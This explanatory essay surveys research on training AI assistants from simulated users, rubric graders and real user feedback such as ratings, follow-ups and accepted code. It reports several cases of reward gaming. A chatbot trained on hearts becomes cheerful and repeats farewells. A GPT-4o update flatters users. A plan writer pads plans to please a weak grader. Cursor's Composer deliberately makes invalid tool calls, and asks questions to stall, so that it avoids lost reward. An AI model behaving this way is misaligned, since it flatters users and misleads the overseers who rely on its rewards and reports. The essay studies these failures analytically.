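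Making simulated users less cooperative is not enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) examined agents trained with users who withheld information. On one customer-service test, in which all the users were simulated, these agents' performance dropped less when users withheld information, but only because they did worse with cooperative users to begin with.

### Research plans graded against a rubric

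Some plans take too long to carry out during training, and their results are too hard to simulate. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans without carrying out any of them. They began with published papers, in which researchers had already worked out what studying their problem required.

For each paper, a language model wrote a research goal and a list of features that a good plan must have. A second model reduced the list to ten. One goal was to improve the instructions that language models receive for using software tools. Its list included requirements that the process run without human help and stop when changes no longer improved the instructions. Some of these requirements appeared in the goal, but the plan writer had to work out others.

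A copy of the plan-writing model, kept unchanged during training, used the rubric to grade each plan. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general rules, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus a penalty if the plan exceeded 750 words. Without a limit, plans had become much longer, because a longer plan has more chances to satisfy each requirement.

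The method assumes that checking a plan against a list is easier than writing the plan. The grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept up. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have led the weaker grader to score these plans too highly. The researchers therefore used the version from step 100.

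Twenty-five machine learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 research goals. Three experts judged each pair, with up to 45 minutes for each judgement.

| Question | Experts who favoured the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meeting the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcomes | 73.4% |
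| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, with no needless complexity | 36.4% |

The trained model did worse on the two qualities that matter most to whoever carries out the plan. The grader had a known weakness here. During training, it rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so. On Planorama's trivia questions, reward models also favoured plans with more steps, which tended to help people less.

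The experts' overall preference is useful evidence that the model improved by the field's standards. But the experts were predicting how the plans would turn out, and reviewers in the research-idea study had been poor at predicting which ideas would work. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carry out the plans. They suggest that researchers can remove unnecessary steps themselves, which is reasonable for an expert but harder for the graduate student the plans were meant to help.

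### What the successful trials have in common

Researchers have also trained tutors on simulated results. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a tutor that is rewarded when a simulated student's second answer is better than the first. The simulated student was trained on records of real learners, and experts rated the resulting tutor above one trained with a role-played student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) ranks such ratings as the lowest level of evidence, below evidence of what students learn and whether they can apply it to new problems. It also warns that a tutor trained to give direct answers can score well on task success while teaching badly, which suggests that even a real student's correct answer may be the wrong result to reward.

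*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gets closer to measuring success. Its assistant learned from simulated users to ask about vague requests. In 456 rounds with 76 people, the researchers scored how closely the output matched a reference. The trained assistant improved the match more than the original did, and participants answered an average of 2.8 questions with it, compared with 4.9 with the original. In one simulated test, however, training had made the assistant ask more questions. The simulation was therefore a good guide to whether people's results would improve, but not to how many questions they would have to answer.

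The two trials with the clearest measured benefits, RLHS and CollabLLM, both used simulated users. But their rewards depended partly on facts the assistant could not change, such as a television's resolution in RLHS and the target document in CollabLLM, and not only on a model's impression. In the trial where training achieved nothing, the whole reward came from model judges reading conversations with a role-played user. Replacing that user with one based on real conversations produced a benefit, but only in what people preferred.

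All of these trials involved tasks that people finished in one sitting, and none trained a model to write plans and then measured how well people carried them out. Planorama's questions would suit such a trial. A developer could reward the model when agents following its plans find the right answer quickly, then compare how well people do with plans from the trained and original versions. Using several different agents would make it harder for the model to learn wording that helps only one of them.

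## What real use records, and training on it

Planorama's participants followed plans for questions that researchers had chosen, but an assistant in everyday use can record people following plans for tasks they already wanted to do. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues, 2026) analysed a year of such records from TWIZ-v2, an assistant for recipes and home repairs that was open to all Alexa users in the United States.

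### Half a recipe

TWIZ-v2 helped users find a task and then presented its steps one at a time. The researchers removed very short conversations and those with many unrelated requests, which left about 30,000. Just over 5,000 of these ended with a rating from 1 to 5. Only 56% of users chose a task, and those who started one completed half its steps on average.

The records show which step someone reached but not what happened in the kitchen. A person who stopped halfway through a recipe may have burned the onions, lost interest, or seen enough to finish without help.

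Ratings averaged 3.05 among users who never started a task, 3.84 among those who started one, and 4.17 among those who finished. Yet progress through the task had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the rating, so it accounted for about 7% of the variation in the ratings' ranks. None of the other 38 features the researchers tried did better.

These figures can't show that finishing a task makes people happier with the assistant. People enjoying themselves are more likely to carry on, and an easy recipe could produce both a finished dish and a good rating. Ratings also clustered at 1 and 5, so people with mild opinions may often have skipped the question. Collecting more conversations of the same kind wouldn't fix these problems. To learn which version of a recipe works better, a company would have to assign versions at random, as Planorama did, and check how the dishes turned out.

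### Judging from a transcript

Ferreira and colleagues also asked three annotators to read 100 of the rated conversations and rate them from the user's point of view. If ratings of 3 or more count as positive, the annotators agreed with one another 80% of the time (kappa = 0.59) but with the users only 61% of the time (kappa = 0.22). The researchers had picked 20 conversations at each rating, so 60 of the 100 had positive user ratings, and calling every conversation positive would have matched the users 60% of the time.

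The annotators were only slightly stricter than the users. They gave an average rating of 2.7, and the users' average is 3.0 in a sample with equal numbers of conversations at each rating. The researchers think the annotators applied stricter standards, but base this on comparing 2.7 with 3.4, the users' average for all rated conversations. Stricter standards also wouldn't change the order in which the annotators ranked the conversations, and their rankings too matched one another much better (correlation 0.70) than they matched the users' (0.24).

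A more likely reason is that all three annotators read the same text, which left out how much time the user had and how the food tasted. A model judge that reads transcripts lacks the same information. If it agrees closely with human annotators, as developers usually hope, it may be missing what they miss. The users' own ratings don't measure success either, because a cook may give an assistant a 5 before its bad advice has caused any problems.

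Real users also behaved differently from people paid to act out similar tasks. Real users' messages averaged 2.9 words, compared with 12.8 in an existing data set of acted conversations. Complex actions, such as asking a question or replacing an ingredient, made up 8.8% of real interactions and 47.5% of acted ones. A simulated cook trained on the acted conversations would talk far more than real users do.

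### What each signal records

People leave other traces besides ratings when they use an assistant. Most of these also show more about what a person liked or noticed than about whether the plan worked.

| Signal | What it mainly records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up, thumbs down or a heart | Liking | The user may not have noticed a mistake or tried the advice yet |
| Rephrased or corrected request | A problem the user noticed | The user may have changed their mind, or have unusual tastes |
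| Accepted suggestion | A choice made by reading | The suggestion may fail later |
| Edit that stays in place | Partly success | Nobody may have checked it |
| Steps completed | Progress | Moving to the next step doesn't prove that the last one worked |
| Return visit | Habit, liking or usefulness | The user may be back because the first plan failed |

Users rarely praise a chatbot's replies, and complaints are much easier to find. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about one message in 1,000. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a model to sort users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 31% of the messages were another attempt at the same request, usually with a hint about what to change, and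 1.25% were praise.

Return visits seem closer to lasting value than reactions do, and the two are correlated. In the Meta data, users who gave hearts to a 10 percentage point higher share of the responses they got on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, however, and sociable people may both give more hearts and come back more often to chat.

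When people give a rating also matters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, that users had rated thumbs up or down. It used a model to flag conversations that might weaken users' own judgement, for example by giving them a complete script for a message to a partner. These received a higher share of thumbs up than average, but the share was well below average when there were signs that a user had acted on such a script and that it had gone badly. Some users told Claude that they had instantly regretted sending a message.

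Part of the drop comes from how the cases were identified, because the model often recognised them by the user's regret. But users who had adopted a false belief with Claude's encouragement, and in some cases acted on it, still gave more thumbs up than average. Most showed no sign of doubting the belief. Waiting until people have acted improves their feedback only if they can recognise a bad result. Even then, these records contain their regret only if they returned to the same conversation to express it.

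### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues tested what happens when a developer trains on reactions. They trained a reward model on a million of the chatbot's responses to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. The versions had the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but differed in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the three versions and collected at least a million messages for each.

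The other two versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts than the one that had no reward for them. Because the assignment was random, the training almost certainly caused the increases. Even the 28% increase amounted to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

The new versions were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of responses from the version with the strongest reward, up from 0.72%, and that version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still writing. The reward model had learned to score farewells highly because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, but a farewell doesn't help someone who is still partway through a recipe.

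Scores for helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but they came from another reward model, trained on annotators' choices, so they don't show that users got less done. The trial does show that a more accurate reward model would not have solved the problem. The one trained on hearts already predicted them very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and training on hearts does little to improve that.

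### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

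The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy. The explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and gave no separate results for each change. The Meta trial varied only the weight on hearts, so it is better evidence that rewarding reactions changes how a model treats people.

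Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good and a small group of real users liked the new version, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Its trial with those users relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Flattery does well on all of these measures when people enjoy it, so the trial was unlikely to expose a fault that came from rewarding what people enjoy.

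OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let experts' concerns block a release even when the figures look good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also says it relied too much on short-term feedback and will give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice whose faults users later discover, such as a message that ends a friendship. It would do less for the Claude users who kept believing something false, because they stayed satisfied.

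Other rewards can partly offset the effect of user ratings. *Who's in Charge?* used one of Anthropic's reward models, trained for honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, to pick the best of up to 32 responses to prompts designed to invite this kind of advice. Picking from more responses made the chosen one neither much more nor much less likely to weaken the user's judgement.

### Learning from what users say next

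A user who replies "add some statistics" is saying what was wrong with the last answer, which a thumbs down doesn't show. Jin and colleagues turned such messages into training data. A model rewrote the earlier answer to follow the user's request, and training then favoured the rewrite over the original. The model also received a summary of each user's preferences, drawn from their other conversations.

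The researchers started with Llama-3.1 8B and had OpenAI's o3 compare its replies with ChatGPT's on conversations from 100 users. Before further training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. After training on answers that a model had rewritten without seeing the user's follow-up, it won 46.3%. When the rewriting model did see the follow-up, Llama won 52.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the rewriting, and the follow-ups added about 6 of the 20 points.

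Ten people also compared replies and preferred the trained model to the original Llama 73% of the time. They did not compare it with the model trained without follow-ups, so their votes don't show that the users' messages made a difference. Like the annotators who read the Alexa transcripts, they were judging replies to other people's requests.

The researchers replaced the ChatGPT answers that users had responded to with new ones from Llama, to avoid training on another company's model. This may have weakened the signal, because a user's request for statistics could now follow an answer that already contained them. It may also be one reason the data needed so much filtering. Without reward models to filter out poor examples, the gain in win rate fell from 23.4 points to 2.5.

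In a separate test, similar training raised average accuracy on four sets of difficult reasoning questions from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users in that test pointed out faulty steps that human annotators had already marked. The result supports training on reliable corrections, which real users may not provide.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less successful with real follow-ups. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to requests that had drawn a complaint, with or without showing it the complaint, and trained two smaller models on the results. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, using the complaints usually raised scores, in one case with WildChat data from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, using the complaints lowered both models' scores, in one case from 52 to 32.

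Several kinds of noise could have contributed. The program that searched for feedback found only 36% of the messages that contained any, and 39% of those it flagged contained none. Praise was also unreliable, because some users praised a model for breaking its safety rules. Many complaints also reflect one person's taste. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan hasn't shown that the first recipe was bad. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a model to keep only the 48% of complaints that would apply to anyone with the same question.

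### Corrections that a judge overlooks

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that user feedback looks useless mainly because model judges fail to notice what it improves. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions. One altered answer gave a database command that would delete every user's account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without a message explaining the fault.

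With the message, Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors, compared with 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with the message and 42.7% without it. In a smaller test, the message said only that something was wrong, which is about as informative as a thumbs down. It still raised the share of errors fixed by 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

The researchers then took the cases in which only the version written with feedback had fixed the error, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which answer was better. The judge saw the question but not the message about the error. It chose the corrected answer 81% of the time when Qwen had written both versions, but only 55% when Gemini 3 Flash had. Otherwise it chose the faulty answer or called a tie.

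This is probably because errors that a strong model misses when revising a plan are also hard for a similar model to detect when judging it. User feedback is most valuable for errors like these, so a developer who relies on a model judge will tend to underestimate the value of that feedback. For example, a person who follows a plan and reports that the third step fails may know something that no available judge can work out from the text.

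The researchers found the same pattern in real conversations, where the judge picked the version that had addressed the complaint 34% and 54% of the time. This evidence is weaker because another model labeled whether each complaint had been addressed, and its labels agreed poorly with a human check (kappa = 0.24), although they had agreed well on the planted errors (kappa = 0.81).

This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' disappointing results, since they too used models to score the answers. It also suggests a risk in the filtering that worked well for Jin and colleagues, because a reward model that discards low-scoring rewrites may discard corrections it can't evaluate. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised individual answers and did not train a model on the feedback, so they haven't shown that such training would help people.

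### Code that people accept and keep

Programmers give coding tools steady feedback by using or ignoring what the tools write. In September 2025, Cursor, the company whose editor METR's programmers had mostly used, described how it trains its autocomplete model, Tab, on this feedback. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and suggests it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion with one key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

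Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. A company that considers interruptions more harmful can raise this threshold by changing the two rewards.

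The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests. The benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps someone trying to concentrate. The higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the accepted code was any better, because programmers accept a suggestion after reading it, much as Planorama's voters picked a plan.

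Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use, which gives a signal closer to a result. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the company can release a new version every five hours this way. In a test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company did not publish margins of error. Code that stays has survived some further work by the programmer, although it may also stay because nobody has looked at it again.

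Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Training originally ignored any attempt in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so the agent learned to make one deliberately when a task looked too hard. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed and corrected both problems. They argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, since people who need working code will complain. That is a fair point about coding, where failures often show up quickly, but the chatbot that kept saying goodbye also had real users, and they gave it more hearts.

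### What it would cost to measure results

Balepur and colleagues recommend training language models on what happens when people use the models' answers. Such records show which plan works and can also show why the other one fails. One of their questions was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. Most voters preferred a plan to find his "biggest box office hit" over one to find his major films, but only 67% of the people given the preferred plan got the answer right, compared with 100% of those given the other. Five people who followed the preferred plan searched for that phrase and landed on a page about the film *John Carter*, so a developer who reads these searches can see which words to change.

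Planorama's $4,000 budget comes to about $13 per pair of plans, and some participants received course credit instead of money. About 60 people per plan would be enough to compare two fairly similar plans reliably. At the same rates, that would cost about $110 per pair, compared with a dollar or more for one person's preference.

A developer who wants training data doesn't need a reliable answer for every pair, though. Suppose a different person tries each plan, and the true success rates are 80% and 70%. In 62% of such pairs, both people succeed or both fail. In the rest, the better plan is the one that succeeds 63% of the time. Each label is unreliable, but random assignment makes the errors independent, so they average out over thousands of pairs, unlike the mistakes that voters share. It therefore makes sense to spread a training budget over many plans with few attempts at each, and to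 save the large groups for a small test set.

Balepur and colleagues also suggest measuring only selected cases this way. For example, measuring only the pairs on which the GPT-4o judge and agent disagreed would have roughly halved Planorama's cost. But this would miss mistakes that everyone makes. In one maths pair, all the voters chose a tidy-looking plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan with an unnecessary final step. To catch cases like this, a developer should add some randomly chosen pairs. They should also add any plan that could do serious damage, such as one that wipes a disk.

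### Experts, better-informed users and better agents

Hiring an expert costs less than running a trial if one careful reading can replace dozens of attempts. Someone who checked the arithmetic would have rejected that tidy-looking plan, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that users' ratings had not shown. Experts have done worse at predicting results, such as how the research ideas would turn out and how AI would affect programmers' speed. They may also find it hard to imagine what confuses a beginner. For a botanist, for example, finding the city where Linnaeus studied is an easy first step. Developers would do better to ask experts whether a plan contains an error or a dangerous step than to ask which of two sound plans will help more.

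Another proposal is to teach users to resist superficial features, but it is hard to know what to teach them. For example, a warning against short plans could have made people's choices worse on Planorama's trivia questions, where shorter plans tended to help more. Participants became faster and more accurate at answering questions as they went on, but the study doesn't show that they became better at choosing plans.

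Agents that make the same kinds of mistakes as people would be the cheapest remedy, if developers could build them. Simulators trained on data from real people seem to do best on tasks similar to their training data, so Planorama's records of searches and intermediate answers are a natural starting point for an agent that searches as people do. Researchers would need to test the agent on questions and people outside its training data before trusting it.

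### Privacy, delay and tasks without an answer key

Learning whether a plan worked often means following a person after the conversation ends. A company that records more can measure results better, but it also learns more about users' health, money or relationships. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude conversations for only a limited time, so researchers studying changes over a year had to use conversations that users had rated. They also looked at each conversation separately, so they often couldn't tell whether someone had acted on advice. A company could ask users for permission to send one question later, such as whether the shelf they asked about is still up. Those who agree and reply may not be typical, but the company wouldn't need to keep watching them.

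Slow results are also hard to use in fast training. The method behind Tab needs feedback on the current version of the model, and Cursor collects it within two hours. If a company waits three months to learn whether an exercise plan worked, it will have replaced its model many times since the plan was written. The user will also have had plenty of other advice by then, so it is hard to tell which message led to the result. Han and colleagues found return visits difficult to predict for similar reasons. Late results are more useful for training a reward model that scores new plans, or for checking whether the quick signals can be trusted. Simulated results avoid the wait, but only where a model can predict what will happen.

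Many plans can't be checked against a correct answer. Two people may follow the same plan for a birthday party and disagree about whether it went well, and both can be right. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that helpfulness is hard to define for subjective tasks. One could ask the user at the start what would count as success, such as spending less than $200 and having time to talk to the guests, and ask afterwards whether it happened. This lets the user set the goal, which reduces the risk of paternalism, and bases the later rating on something more definite than how pleasant the assistant was. People can still misremember, or realise halfway through that they wanted something else.
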